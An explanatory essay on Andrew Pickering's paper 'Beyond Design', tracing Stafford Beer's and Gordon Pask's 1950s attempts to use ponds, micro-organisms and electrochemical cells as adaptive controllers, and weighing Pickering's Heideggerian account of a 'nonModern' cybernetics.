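# Andrew Pickering's "Beyond Design": biological computers, hylozoism and nonhuman agency

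## What does "Beyond Design" argue, and what does a reader need to know first?

Cybernetics is the science of systems that regulate themselves and adapt through feedback, in which the effects of one action alter the next. It took shape after the Second World War. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the British cyberneticians Stafford Beer, who ran a research group at a steel company, and Gordon Pask, an inventor, tried to use ponds, small organisms and electrochemical cells as computers. Andrew Pickering's "Beyond Design: Cybernetics, Biological Computers and Hylozoism" (2009) studies those attempts and the picture of nature behind them. Hylozoism is the doctrine that matter is alive.

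Pickering earned a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, left the field around 1975 and retrained as a sociologist and historian of science at Edinburgh. His colleagues there explained scientific beliefs by the social interests of the people who held them. He could not find such interests at work among particle physicists, and instead came to describe research as a back-and-forth in which scientists try something, the material world resists, and they change their apparatus, theories or aims in response. His book *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) is about this process. He turned to cybernetics in the late 1990s and presented "Beyond Design" at a conference in Copenhagen in 2005. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published it online in December 2008 and in print in 2009, in a special issue on technology and science.

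"Beyond Design" argues that the history of science and technology contains two paradigms. In the one Pickering calls Modern, people first acquire knowledge of nature and then use it to master nature. He finds the other, which he calls nonModern, in British cybernetics, a form of science and engineering "that does not seek to dominate nature through knowledge". In a 2025 talk, *Pickering's Cybernetics*, he recalled looking for the common essence of the cyberneticians' writings, concluded that there was none, and admitted that he "made up my own story of what they had in common". The two paradigms are therefore an interpretation, which should be judged by how well it explains what the cyberneticians Beer and Pask did.

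### Heidegger and the river

Pickering describes the Modern paradigm as the one the German philosopher Martin Heidegger despised. Heidegger called it enframing. By this he meant that people set themselves apart from nature and treat it as a "standing reserve", a stock of material for production and consumption, and end up treating themselves the same way.

Pickering's essay *New Ontologies* takes a concrete case from the writer John McPhee. The lower Mississippi once ran between natural banks about three feet high and flooded from time to time. European settlers built fixed towns beside it and raised the banks to protect them. The river rose too, so they kept raising the banks until New Orleans sat inside a ring of earthworks thirty feet high. Until 1928 the engineers followed the best hydrology of the day, which wrongly predicted that closing the river's side outlets would make it flow faster,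 dig out its own bed and sink. In 1963 they installed a 250,000-ton barrier to stop the river from changing course into the Atchafalaya, a lower river nearby. The floods of 1972 and 1973 badly damaged the works, which had cost $86 million, and another structure cost a further $300 million.

Pickering's alternative was to let the river move during a drought, with the population prepared. This is close to Heidegger's other term, revealing, which Pickering takes to mean finding out what the world has to offer and going along with it. The example makes the contrast clear, but it may not show all that he wants, since the barrier did hold, if only just, and a city lay downstream.

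The contrast between enframing and revealing is somewhat neater than Heidegger's own. Daniel (2022), a doctoral thesis on Heidegger, explains that for Heidegger technology itself reveals the world as standing reserve, so enframing is one way of revealing rather than its opposite. In a later essay, *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*, Pickering uses a different word, poiesis, for acting with nature instead of acting on it.

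Pickering also disagrees with Heidegger, who, as Pickering reads him, thought that there was only one kind of science and that it always served enframing. Pickering offers cybernetics as a counter-example from within science and engineering. He takes the diagnosis from Heidegger but rejects the claim that science has no other way to proceed. Cybernetics is a bold choice, because Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field in 1948, defined it as the study of "control and communication", and critics have long attacked it as a science of policing. Pickering replies that the cyberneticians who interest him used "control" to mean something closer to getting along with what one cannot predict.

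### A cockroach in place of a circuit

"Beyond Design" opens with a robot that Garnet Hertz began building in 2004, when he was a graduate student at the University of California, Irvine. Hertz describes it in Conceptlab's *Cockroach Controlled Mobile Robot*. A piece of velcro holds a Madagascan hissing cockroach above a modified trackball, the kind of ball that moves a cursor on a screen. When the insect walks, it turns the ball, the trackball sends out electrical pulses, and motors drive the three-wheeled robot in the same direction. Distance sensors at the front, four in the first version and eight in the later ones, switch on a bright light on whichever side an obstacle lies. Cockroaches run from light, so the insect should turn away from the lamp and steer the robot clear of the obstacle.

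An ordinary robot has a microcontroller, a small computer with a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Hertz's robot uses a cockroach instead, so nobody had to write the program or find out how the insect's nerves turn light into movement. Hertz designed the frame, the motors and the two connections, one that delivers light to the cockroach and one that uses its walking to drive the motors.

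The arrangement worked only in part. The lights never produced consistent avoidance in any of the robot's three versions, and the cockroach sometimes drove into walls at full speed. Hertz had relied only on the knowledge that cockroaches avoid light, but their behaviour turned out to be more complicated. When asked whether the cockroach controls the robot better than a computer would, Hertz answers "likely not", depending on what "better" means.

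### Knowing and doing

Pickering explains why anyone would build machines this way by turning to ontology, a view of what the world is made of and how it behaves. *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), his essay on Beer, sets out two ontologies. Conventional information systems presuppose a regular, law-like world that we can know more or less completely and therefore control. They accumulate representations, such as descriptions, models and records, which somebody may or may not act on later. Cybernetics starts from a world that can always surprise us, and Pickering argues that in such a world performance, meaning what a thing does, matters more than representation. For a driver, a road map is a representation, and the small corrections made at the wheel are performance. Beer complained that most firms steer with their eyes on the rear-view mirror.

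In an interview printed with the essay, Pickering says he objects to representation only when people treat it as a self-enclosed activity, apart from the practical work in which they use it.

Beer expected surprises because of how he classified systems in his first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). He sorted them by complexity and by whether they are deterministic, meaning the same start always leads to the same result, or probabilistic, meaning one can give only the odds of a result. Pickering reproduces this classification in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), a history of British cybernetics that covers much of the same material as the paper at greater length.

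| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | window catch, billiards, machine-shop layout | penny tossing, jellyfish movements, statistical quality control |
| Complex | digital computer, planetary system, automation | stockholding, conditioned reflexes, industrial profitability |
| Exceedingly complex | none | the economy, the brain, the company |

Beer insisted that there are no sharp boundaries between the classes. Physics can deal with billiard balls, statistics with pennies, and operational research with stockholding. Operational research, Beer's own trade, is the mathematical study of how to run an operation well. He assigned the bottom row to cybernetics. He thought a company resembles a cross between an economy and a brain, because it is not alive but has to survive, adapt and learn as if it were.

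Pickering describes these last systems as unknowable in principle. Beer was more guarded. He wrote only that one could not reasonably expect anybody ever to describe the economy in full, and he allowed that research on the brain was slowly progressing. If a full description is out of reach for any manager who has to act this year, that is reason enough to look for machines that can do without it, but it does not show that the world is unknowable in principle. For that stronger claim, the reader has to rely on Pickering. In a 2010 talk, *Sketches of Another Future*, Pickering allows a second reading, in which such systems keep changing, so today's knowledge goes out of date.

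### The homeostat

Beer and Pask's model for a machine that could cope with surroundings nobody had described to it was the homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes its construction in detail. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and the currents it receives from them move its own magnet. Every movement thus changes the currents, which change the movements, and so on round the loops.

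Whether the magnets settle depends on the components that set the strength and direction of each incoming current. With some values, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there when someone pushes them, while with others they swing outward faster and faster. Ashby could set the values by hand or let a stepping switch in each unit set them. Each switch had 25 positions, whose values he had taken from a published table of random numbers. Four switches allow 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations.

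As long as a magnet stays within about 45 degrees of the centre, its switch stays where it is. If the magnet swings further, a relay closes and the switch steps to its next position, which gives the unit a new and arbitrary set of connections. If the magnet is still beyond the limit, the switch steps again. The stepping ends when the units reach a combination that keeps all the magnets within the limit. The machine doesn't calculate which position would be best, and earlier failures don't make the next position more likely to succeed. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

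He tested the machine by disrupting it. In one trial, a single unit fed back into itself, and he reversed a connection to make the magnet unstable. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another trial he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The units became unstable, then settled into a new wiring that was stable only with the fibre in place, so they became unstable again when he removed it.

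Ashby also compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the wing controls the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep doing so. A homeostat would do the same only until the roll passed its limit, and would then try other connections until one of them levelled the plane. This is an advantage, although the aircraft has to roll a long way before anything improves. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit himself, and so decided in advance what would count as success.

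The homeostat rewires itself when things go wrong, and Pickering stresses that it does so without any picture of its surroundings. He contrasts it with the orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, which represents a world whose motions we can calculate.

### Vetoes and variety

Beer was most interested in what happens when two such machines adapt to each other. Pickering explains this as reciprocal vetoing. Suppose unit A is at position 4 and unit B is at position 11, and this pairing sends A's magnet past its limit. A's relay closes and its switch moves to 5. B has in effect vetoed A's position 4, simply because of how B is wired. Now suppose that A at 5 sends B's magnet past its limit. B's switch moves to 12, so A has vetoed B's position 11. If the pair 5 and 12 keeps both magnets near the centre, the vetoes stop and both units stay put. There are 625 possible pairs of positions.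 Position 5 works for A only when B is at 12, and a different partner might veto it at once.

The same machinery can run one-sidedly, with one unit's wiring fixed so that only the other can change, as in the two-unit trial that Ashby published. Pickering reports that Ashby thought of psychiatric treatment this way, with the doctor standing firm while the patient reconfigured repeatedly until something like normality appeared. Beer took up the two-sided version, imagining a factory and an artificial brain vetoing each other's states until they reached an arrangement that both could sustain.

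Such a brain would need a great many states to choose from. Ashby measured this by variety, the number of different states a system can take, which for one of his units is at most 25. His Law of Requisite Variety holds that a controller can succeed only if it has at least as much variety as its environment. If there are six possible disturbances, each of which calls for a different response, a controller with six responses can bring about the same good result every time. A controller with three must use some response for more than one disturbance, and will get at least one of them wrong. In general, if no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances, then *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different results, here 6/3 = 2. Enough variety is necessary for success but does not guarantee it, since the controller still has to find the right response.

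This was a practical problem for Beer. A steel mill and its market can be in far more states than a box with a 25-position switch, and Ashby's attempt at a more ambitious machine failed in the 1950s. Beer therefore looked for materials that already had the variety he needed, such as a pond.

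## What did Beer and Pask try to make compute, and did it work?

Beer wanted his pond to run a factory. In June 1960, at a symposium on self-organisation at the University of Illinois, he discussed the automatic factory, an idea then attracting great interest in the United States. In such a factory, machines control other machines and pass materials from one operation to the next without human labour. Beer thought the idea did not go far enough. *The Cybernetic Brain* recounts that he compared the automatic factory to a "spinal dog", a dog whose nervous system has been surgically disconnected from the higher parts of its brain. The factory could correct small errors in its own running, much as the dog keeps its reflexes. But it might suit one kind of market so closely that it could not survive a sharp change, and its few remaining managers had only slow and occasional contact with the machines.

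### The missing U-machine

Beer's remedy was an artificial brain made of three machines. The T-machine would take in figures on orders, supplies, finance and stocks and sort them into meaningful patterns. The V-machine would do the reverse, turning decisions about such patterns into instructions to order stock or change production. The U-machine, a kind of homeostat, would sit between them and search for a stable relation between the company and its surroundings. Managers would stand outside the arrangement and decide which factories to encourage and which to close.

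Beer tried the scheme at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a division of United Steel that made steel rods. His team grouped the mill's data into 19 streams, from tons bought to tons requested, and combined these into 12 measures, six for the company and six for its environment. The measures were based on ratios of expected to actual performance, which Beer also used to correct forecasts. In an invented example, a model predicts 100 tons a day and the mill keeps producing 80. The ratio is 100/80 = 1.25, and dividing the next forecast by 1.25 brings it down to 80, without anyone having to find out why the model was wrong.

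The team worked out the 12 values every day and plotted them on boards in an operations room. All of this was operational research done by people. The researchers chose how to group the data, a choice Beer meant to eventually leave to the brain. The mill's managers played the part of the U-machine by looking at the results and deciding what to do. Beer was confident that he could automate the T-machine and the V-machine, but he had built neither.

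Beer had not yet defined what the U-machine should keep within limits, either. Pickering suggests profitability as an example. Without such a limit, nothing prompts a homeostat to change. By 1960 the mill's data were in order and Beer had a rough idea of what a brain should do with them, but the mill still had no brain.

### Children, water fleas and a leech

The material for a U-machine needed high variety, and Beer had to be able to connect it to a business so that each responded to changes in the other. Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, explain that Beer ruled out electronics from the start because someone has to design a circuit in detail, and the design restricts what it can do. The material would also need training. Pickering, writing for the website Metanexus, says the plan was for a manager to watch the system and somehow reinforce the moves he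 approved of, until it performed well enough for him to withdraw.

Beer first experimented with children, presumably his own. In 1956 he set up a game in which their moves switched on coloured lights, and the lights guided their next moves. By following the lights, the children solved simultaneous equations without knowing it, for example by finding two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 2. Their success suggested that a living thing could produce an answer without understanding the question, which was what Beer hoped for from simpler organisms. But the game worked only because Beer had built the equations into it, and he had no such equations for a steel company.

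Beer next considered using mice, with cheese as the reward. He thought about a "mouse language" of boxes, ladders, see-saws and cages connected by pulleys, through which the animals could affect one another. Bird and Di Paolo write that he tried this with groups of mice, but Beer's 1962 progress report mentions only some effort to devise the language and adds that "no actual machines were built". His report is earlier and more specific, so the mouse machine is best regarded as an idea. Beer also considered rats, pigeons, bees, ants and termites, but did not try them.

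The first animals Beer put in a tank were *Daphnia*, freshwater crustaceans a few millimetres long. He mixed iron filings with the dead leaves they ate, and they swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnet. For the input, he tried to make electromagnets vary with conditions outside the tank. The output was the change in the tank's electrical properties as the animals adapted. The colony looked promising at first, because the animals still moved with some freedom within the pattern the magnets imposed, and the colony could replace its own losses. But the filings they did not eat built up in the water as a suspension of tiny permanent magnets, and whatever organisation had begun to form collapsed.

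Using light avoided that problem. *Euglena* is a single-celled organism that lives by photosynthesis and reverses its response to light when the brightness reaches a critical level. Beer kept millions of them in a tank. The input was a small lamp, and the output was a photocell that measured how much light the culture absorbed. He also sketched a *Euglena* homeostat in which one photocell's reading would turn another lamp up or down, much as each of Ashby's units acts on the others. The cultures were hard to maintain, the cells tended to lie still, and attempts to isolate a livelier strain failed. *Euglena* also multiply in good light and lose their chlorophyll after long darkness, so any signal Beer sent with the lamp could alter the culture that received it.

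A Dr Gilbert, who had been trying to improve the cultures, suggested using an entire ecosystem, which might be more stable than a single species. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. *Hydra*, *Cyclops*, *Daphnia* and a leech were visible to the naked eye, and many smaller organisms were visible under the microscope. He kept using the lamps and photocells, and tinkered with the tank "from time to time in the middle of the night".

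The pond failed as a controller because, as Bird and Di Paolo put it, its feedback to the environment was too ambiguous. For example, a photocell measures only the light that reaches it, and its reading may fall because algae have multiplied, mud has risen or the leech has swum past. The pond has an enormous number of states, but a factory connected to it through a photocell can respond only to the few that the photocell can distinguish. Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses that reach the factory, so it gives the pond less support than Beer hoped. Beer saw at least part of the difficulty. In the same report, he asked whether anyone really knew how to experiment with black boxes (systems studied only through their inputs and outputs) of such high variety.

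Beer returned to the subject in 1986, in a popular history of computing. He recalled that when the work began, nobody was sure that transistors would become reliable, and some scientists had tried to make micro-organisms compute. He said that one such computer in 1950s England took four hours to solve an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes at most. It is unclear which experiment he meant, because he names neither the organism nor the equation, and in the passages that Pickering quotes from the 1962 report, only the children solve equations.

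### Pask's threads

Pask worked on the same problem with a chemical cell, and Pickering thinks this line of research probably went furthest. Pask didn't see ponds and cells as very different. In *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), he used "network" for any set of connected, active physical things, and counted a marsh among the natural networks that organise themselves.

Pask placed several small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt in acidic solution, and connected them to a supply that could deliver only a limited current. At the more negative electrodes, dissolved iron turns into solid metal, and a thread of iron grows along the path where most current flows. Iron conducts far better than the solution, so the thread carries more current as it grows and tends to keep growing along the same path. The acid also dissolves iron, so a thread that carries no current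 tends to disappear.

A growing thread puts out branches in many directions. Most of them dissolve, and the one that follows the strongest current survives, though a thread may fork where two paths are about equally good. Because the supply of current is limited, one thread's growth leaves less for the rest. Sometimes several unstable neighbours merge into a single structure instead. The network at any moment therefore depends on both the present current and the metal that earlier currents left behind.

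This gives the cell a partial memory. When Pask let a network settle and then sent the current through different electrodes, a new network slowly formed. When he restored the first pattern of current, something like the first network grew back. The longer the first network had been stable, the more slowly it broke down and the faster it returned. Bird and Di Paolo call this an elementary form of learning.

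At the 1960 symposium, Beer said that one of Pask's dishes might in effect be inverting a matrix of order 20,000, a table of 400 million numbers, at a cost of perhaps ten cents. Nobody would know the answer, but Beer did not mind, because he wanted to use it and didn't need to read it. To use it, he would have had to connect the dish to a factory. He never got that far, so the claim about the matrix remains untested.

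### The ear

Beer often travelled from Sheffield to London to work through the night with Pask. On one of these visits, in 1956 or 1957, they discussed whether a machine could adapt to a change its designer had not foreseen. Pask had already put barriers in the dishes, and the threads had grown over them. That night they cut pieces out of some threads and left the current on. The threads regrew, and each gap moved from the positive electrode towards the negative one until it disappeared.

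Beer and Pask were excited, but decided that cuts and barriers were fairly trivial disturbances, so Pask proposed sound. Nothing in the cell was designed for hearing, but sound waves could in principle affect a liquid. They attached instruments to one or more electrodes to measure the cell's electrical response to sound, and rewarded a response by increasing the current. Towards dawn they lowered a microphone from an upstairs window to pick up the traffic in Baker Street. Beer leaned out of the window while Pask watched the cell and said, "It's growing an ear."

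Extra current works as a reward because it lets the cell grow more metal without determining where the metal goes. Suppose vibration changes the current slightly in one arrangement of threads and hardly at all in another. If the supply of current rises whenever the change appears, the responsive arrangement gains metal while others dissolve, and the next round starts from a network that responds a little better. Temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affect the threads, so they could serve as stimuli too.

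Pask described further experiments in a 1959 paper. He first grew a network that responded to a 50-hertz tone and, with more training, could tell it from a 100-hertz tone. He also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity. He had specified none of these sensors in advance, and he concluded that such a cell could change its own relation to its surroundings by building sense organs. Beer thought it might be the first device ever to do so. But the cell was only partly independent, because Pask and Beer decided to reward it with current for responding to sound, and it supplied only the means of responding.

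### Has anyone repeated it?

The story of the ear comes from a memoir Beer published in 2001, more than forty years after the event. By then he could not recall exactly how they had rewarded the cell. Pask's paper is much better evidence because he wrote it within two or three years of the event, but he too left the practical details unclear, even though he went on studying such cells at the University of Illinois. It would help to know how often the trained cell told the two tones apart, how an untrained cell behaved, and how the sound reached the liquid. The last point matters because of the choice of tones. British mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz, and ordinary power supplies often hum at 100. Stray current from the apparatus could perhaps have been mistaken for a response to sound unless Pask took care to exclude it.

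Bird and Di Paolo knew of no independent replication. Later researchers used computer models instead. *Adaptive growth processes*, a conference paper, offers a very simple model of how a mechanism that distinguishes two sounds could emerge from a uniform solution. Egbert, Kolezhitskiy and Virgo (2019), in *Steering the Growth of Adaptive Self-Preserving Dissipative Structures*, simulated the growth and decay of threads in ferrous sulphate as a first step towards recreating the results. All three of the ways they tried to steer the threads into a chosen shape by varying the current had some effect. The best one combined feedback that held the current constant with an oscillation imposed from outside. The simulation makes it more believable that Pask could shape a network through its current supply. But steering threads into a target shape is easier than growing an ear, because the experimenter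 knows beforehand what to aim for.

People have reproduced the simpler behaviour outside the computer. In *Pask Present*, the catalogue of an exhibition in Vienna, Glanville and Müller (2008) describe a work by the artist Richard Brown. Branching copper threads grow in several glasses wired to one supply, and the fastest-growing thread takes the most charge. Brown had made an earlier piece in 1997, before he knew of Pask, from copper, aluminium and iron in a conducting solution. Its iron threads appeared only in 2005 and took months to grow. The exhibition also included a demonstration by Axon Technologies, which had developed a computer memory on a similar principle. Pressing a button made a metal thread grow between two electrodes and complete a circuit. With the switch set the other way, the thread shrank and broke the connection. This took minutes in the demonstration and takes nanoseconds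 in the memory itself. The company told the organisers it had never heard of Pask.

Axon's threads grow and shrink much as Pask said his did. The company had not heard of him, so this is good independent evidence that he described those two processes correctly. Brown's competing threads are not independent in the same way, because he took the idea from Pask's experiments. None of these devices learned to sense anything, and an engineer has decided what each connection in Axon's memory will do. Pask wrote in 1982 that R. M. Stewart had built improved versions of his cells in California, but that the threads were too cumbersome for practical use. The evidence for the ear is therefore still the word of the two men who grew it. The result is physically plausible, and Pask reported it promptly, but it has not been established.

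### Why the work stopped

Beer began his 1962 report, the last on this research, by admitting that everything in it was "very much a spare time activity", and he wished for an endowed project to pay for it. United Steel had supported the Templeborough study, which looked like operational research. A tank of pond water looked like biology, but biologists do not manage factories, so no department or profession had a reason to take on the work. Beer had also left United Steel in 1961 to found a consulting firm.

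Pickering accepts that the lack of a working U-machine, or even a convincing prototype, partly explains why the work ended. He adds that the electronic computer would not have got far either if it had been left to a few hobbyists. This is a fair point about the *Daphnia* and the *Euglena*, since a paid biologist with a laboratory might have solved the problems with filings and sluggish cells. It is less convincing for the pond, because even with money for more lamps and photocells, Beer would still have needed a way to tell which of the pond's many changes meant anything for a steel mill.

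Later in the 1960s Beer tried to create a National Institute of Cybernetics at Brunel University, in west London, with posts for Pask and another cybernetician, Frank George. The chairman of the publishing company where Beer then worked agreed to pay part of the cost, but was ousted in a boardroom coup before the fund-raising dinner, which brought in no donations. Brunel went ahead with a small department, which closed in the early 1980s.

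By then Beer had long since given up the idea of a factory without human managers. From 1972 he published his viable system model, a plan for organising a firm modelled on the human nervous system. In this plan, managers occupied the positions where he had once hoped to put a pond, as they always had at Templeborough.

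## How can a system be put to work without designing or understanding its insides?

Beer tried a pond because he thought engineers did a great deal of work that they might have avoided by using what was already in the world. That reason doesn't depend on whether his own pond worked. Pickering describes the avoidable work as detours between a problem and its solution, through symbols, blueprints and the centuries it took to learn how to master matter.

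### Three detours

A computer can run a factory only after somebody has described the factory in numbers, and its results must then be turned back into orders and furnace settings. In the discussion after his 1960 talk, quoted in *The Cybernetic Brain*, Beer gave two reasons for disliking the comparison between his machines and computers. First, a computer stores an item in memory the way a cloakroom stores a parcel, while Beer had in mind something more like a path that gets easier to follow with use. Second, computer builders spend a great deal to make every intermediate result readable, while Beer only wanted to use those results, as with the matrix in Pask's dish.

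For example, an engineer could solve a set of equations to find the proportions in which a branching irrigation channel divides water among fields. A farmer who only wants wet fields can ignore these figures, but if one field stays dry, he will want them to find out why. Beer's remark omits this use of a readable answer.

Engineers need blueprints because they usually start with parts that do nothing by themselves. Beer complained that builders of machines see their materials as "inert lumps of matter", and so have to "design the damn thing". Chip makers, for instance, specify the arrangement of chemical elements on the silicon. Beer preferred to start with a material that already did too much and restrict it, as a gardener ties in some shoots of a vine and prunes others but doesn't have to make it grow. In a passage that Bird and Di Paolo quote, he described this as constraining a high-variety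 fabric instead of fabricating one by blueprint.

Chip makers can draw such blueprints only because of centuries of research into matter. According to Pickering, Beer argued that perhaps nobody needed to do that research. This is the weakest of the three points, because Beer's photocells and electromagnets and Pask's platinum electrodes all came out of it.

A pond controlling the Templeborough mill would still have needed symbols, because Beer's team first reduced the mill to 12 daily measures. The detour through symbols would have been shorter, though, because nobody would have had to write rules for turning the measures into decisions. Pickering makes a larger concession in *Andy Pickering*, a 2022 interview for The Santiago Boys, a project on Beer's work in Chile. He says that finding the right variables and getting the pond to respond to them "required a deep understanding of the factory's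 functioning" and of the pond's ecosystem. If so, Beer's method requires people to understand the controller's connections instead of its insides, and it saves work only where the connections are the easier part.

### Training by approval

In Metanexus' *H-*, Pickering outlines the alternative to design. Someone finds a material that already adapts to its surroundings and couples it to the task. Beer and Pask wanted a material that would change its behaviour to suit a new situation, so a fixed reflex, such as the cockroach's tendency to run from light that Hertz's robot uses, is not enough. The manager then "somehow" reinforces the moves he approves of, and withdraws once he finds the results acceptable.

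The word "somehow" leaves the hardest step unexplained. In an invented example, a factory makes steel rods and needs a weekly profit of £8,000 to £12,000. A photocell beside a pond gives readings from 0 to 100, and for each point the factory makes 10 tons of rods the following week. At a reading of 60, it makes 600 tons, cannot sell them all, and earns £5,000, so the manager gives the pond no reward. Meanwhile, algae spread, less light reaches the photocell, and the reading falls to 50. The factory makes 500 tons, sells them, and earns £9,000, so the manager rewards the pond with extra hours of lamplight.

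In Pask's cell, the extra current could reach the specific threads that had helped, but lamplight falls on the whole pond. The manager wanted the pond to keep doing what it had done, but the light makes the algae multiply again, the reading drops to 40, and the factory makes 400 tons when it could have sold 500. To reward the right thing, he would have to know which change in the pond had helped, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

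He could copy the homeostat instead, stirring the pond whenever profit leaves the range and leaving it alone otherwise. Unsatisfactory arrangements would then break up and satisfactory ones would last, without anyone knowing what distinguished them. But the search would be blind, so if one arrangement in fifty suits the factory and each takes a week to try, the first success would take fifty weeks on average, with losses in most of them.

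Under either scheme, people choose what the photocell controls, how many tons each point is worth, what counts as a reward or a disturbance, and when to stop supervising. They don't specify which organisms flourish or how these produce a workable reading. People also choose the quantity to keep within bounds, and that choice can matter as much as any blueprint. Beer never settled which quantity this should be. If it were weekly profit, a controller that also set the maintenance budget could keep it in range for months by letting the machinery wear out.

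Pask had already built a machine that coped with a person learning to type, a process nobody understood. In 1956 he, his wife Elizabeth and the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood applied for the patent that covered SAKI, the "self-adaptive keyboard instructor". It trained operators of the punches that put data on cards for computers. Bird and Di Paolo explain that SAKI displayed a character and lit a lamp showing the position of the right key. The faster the operator answered correctly, the more charge a capacitor stored for that character. A higher charge dimmed the lamp and shortened the time allowed on the next attempt, and mistakes brought back the light and the extra time.

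SAKI could make an expert of a novice in four to six weeks, with two 35-minute sessions each working day. By a conservative estimate, it cut training time by 30 to 50 percent. Its makers sold or leased fifty machines. Its designers needed no theory of how people learn to type, but they did need to experiment with the coupling between machine and operator. When a prototype made all the characters harder at once, the operator's performance swung back and forth as the exercise alternated between too hard and too easy, so they let the difficulty of each character vary separately.

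This is much better evidence for Beer and Pask's approach than the pond, because the machine worked and people paid for it. But its designers knew the correct key for every character and could measure success by speed and errors, whereas nobody had a list of correct decisions for a steel company.

### A forecast that corrects itself

Beer's self-correcting forecasts at Templeborough were a compromise between a full model and a biological computer such as a pond, and by 1960 he had used the method for ten years. A single weighting, which nobody tries to analyse, accounts for whatever the modellers overlooked, including their own arithmetic errors.

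In the earlier example, where the mill makes 80 tons when the model predicts 100, a raw forecast of 150 for a busier day becomes 150 × 80/100 = 120. This is right if the mill always makes four-fifths of what the model predicts, whatever the reason. If a fault instead reduces output by a flat 20 tons a day, the mill will make 130. The corrected forecast is then 10 tons too low, which is still closer than the raw forecast, at 20 tons too high.

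If the correction uses only the latest day's figures, the first forecast after someone repairs the fault will be too low and the second will be right. The method therefore adjusts to a change one day late, without identifying its cause. It is a modest version of Beer's idea because it keeps the symbols and the model and leaves only the errors unexplained. One advantage over the pond is that the method compares its forecasts with actual output every day, whether or not a manager is watching.

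Beer kept working this way. In the 1970s he helped to plan Cybersyn, a computer-aided system for managing the Chilean economy. Pickering told The Santiago Boys that its models were always meant to be revisable in light of what happened. But Cybersyn "hardly got started" in practice, as Pickering told Davenport (2021) in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, so it does not show how well this approach works for a whole economy.

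### A management style of its own

Pickering himself raises the objection that a profit range fixed in advance looks much like Heidegger's enframing, with a pond instead of a chip. He grants that chip engineers have to struggle with stubborn materials like everyone else. But a chip that doesn't do what their plan requires is junk, and Beer also had a definite goal, to replace the factory's human manager.

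Pickering's reply comes from Pask, who thought a biological controller would have its own management style, unlike that of any human manager. People would have to discover this style and find out whether they could adapt to it. Two ponds might both keep the rod factory's profit in range, one by holding output steady and the other by alternating frantic weeks with idle ones. The profit target doesn't determine which the workforce will get.

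Musicolour, a machine that Pask first built in 1953, is an example of such mutual adaptation. It turned music into a light show, with no fixed link between sounds and lights. When the music became repetitive, the machine stopped responding to the repeated sounds and altered its own settings, so a performer who wanted a lively display had to vary what he played. Bird and Di Paolo report that musicians learned to train the machine to reinforce combinations they liked, and Pask wrote that a performer came to regard it as an extension of himself.

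The reply answers the charge that Beer wanted only a chip made of pond water. It fits less well with Pickering's remark, in the Metanexus essay, that a trained biological computer is "a sort of model of the human manager" and inherits the manager's practical competence. The more closely a manager's approval shapes the system, the less room it has for a style of its own. Musicolour's performers were also free to leave if they disliked what the machine did. In Beer's factory, the workers would have to adapt to whatever the manager approved.

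### When conditions change

A manager who withdraws after a good year has seen only how the pond behaved that year. Since nobody understands the pond's workings, he can't use them to predict what it will do when a competitor halves its prices.

Beer's answer, as Pickering reconstructs it, was that living systems already deal with changes nobody could foresee. A pond survives them, and our bodies keep a nearly constant temperature whatever we eat and wherever we go. If we had to control all the relevant processes consciously, we would probably soon die. In this sense Beer did believe that a pond was cleverer than he was. It could adapt to problems it couldn't describe, and he hoped that in biological computers "solutions to problems simply grow".

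These examples show that a system can cope with disturbances without representing them, but not that it will protect something other than itself. Suppose that Beer dims the lamp whenever profit falls, so that trouble in the factory disturbs the pond. Species that need less light replace the others, and the pond reaches a new balance even though the factory goes bankrupt. The human body holds its temperature because natural selection favoured bodies that did so, but ponds have no comparable history of depending on a factory's profits.

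Pickering attributes the failure of the whole project to the problem of getting adaptive systems "to care about our projects", and says there was no difficulty in principle. But the pond's survival is evidence about the factory only if the two are coupled so that one cannot do well while the other fails. Without that coupling, Beer's appeal to survival gives the manager no reason to withdraw. If he stays to keep correcting the pond, the factory still has a human manager.

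### Circuits that nobody drew

Later engineers ran this kind of search in electronics, the medium Beer had ruled out. They used chips whose internal connections a computer can rewire. In artificial evolution, a program generates many random wirings and scores each one on a task. It keeps the better ones, combines and slightly alters them to make a new generation, and repeats.

Bird and Di Paolo describe two results. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a small corner of such a chip that could tell a signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. A conventional designer would use timers to count the cycles, or a network of resistors and capacitors, but Thompson's circuit had neither. Paul Layzell built his own rewirable board, and one of his experiments produced the "evolved radio". Bird and Di Paolo say it was probably the first device since Pask's ear to configure a novel sensor. Bird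 studied the radio with Layzell, so he is not a neutral judge of its historical importance.

Thompson's task is close to the one Pask reported, in which threads learned to distinguish two tones. The method also avoids two of the pond's difficulties. Each score belongs to a particular wiring, so the program can identify what to keep, and a bad wiring wastes a moment on a laboratory bench instead of a week's production. The results therefore support Beer's claim that one can get a useful device by constraining a rich material, without designing the device first. They don't support his hope of skipping the centuries of physics, since the material was a manufactured chip.

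Such circuits can be hard to understand afterwards. Bird and Di Paolo cite Valentino Braitenberg's "law" that it is easier to build something with complex behaviour than to analyse it. One response is to leave only a little unspecified at a time, so that most of what the experimenter already knows still applies. Pask took the more radical view that anyone who wants to use a network's powers of self-organisation must look at it as a natural historian would. A naturalist watches an animal in many conditions. A manager who watched a pond this way would learn more about it than he could from its record in training, but he still wouldn't know how it would behave in conditions he had not yet seen.

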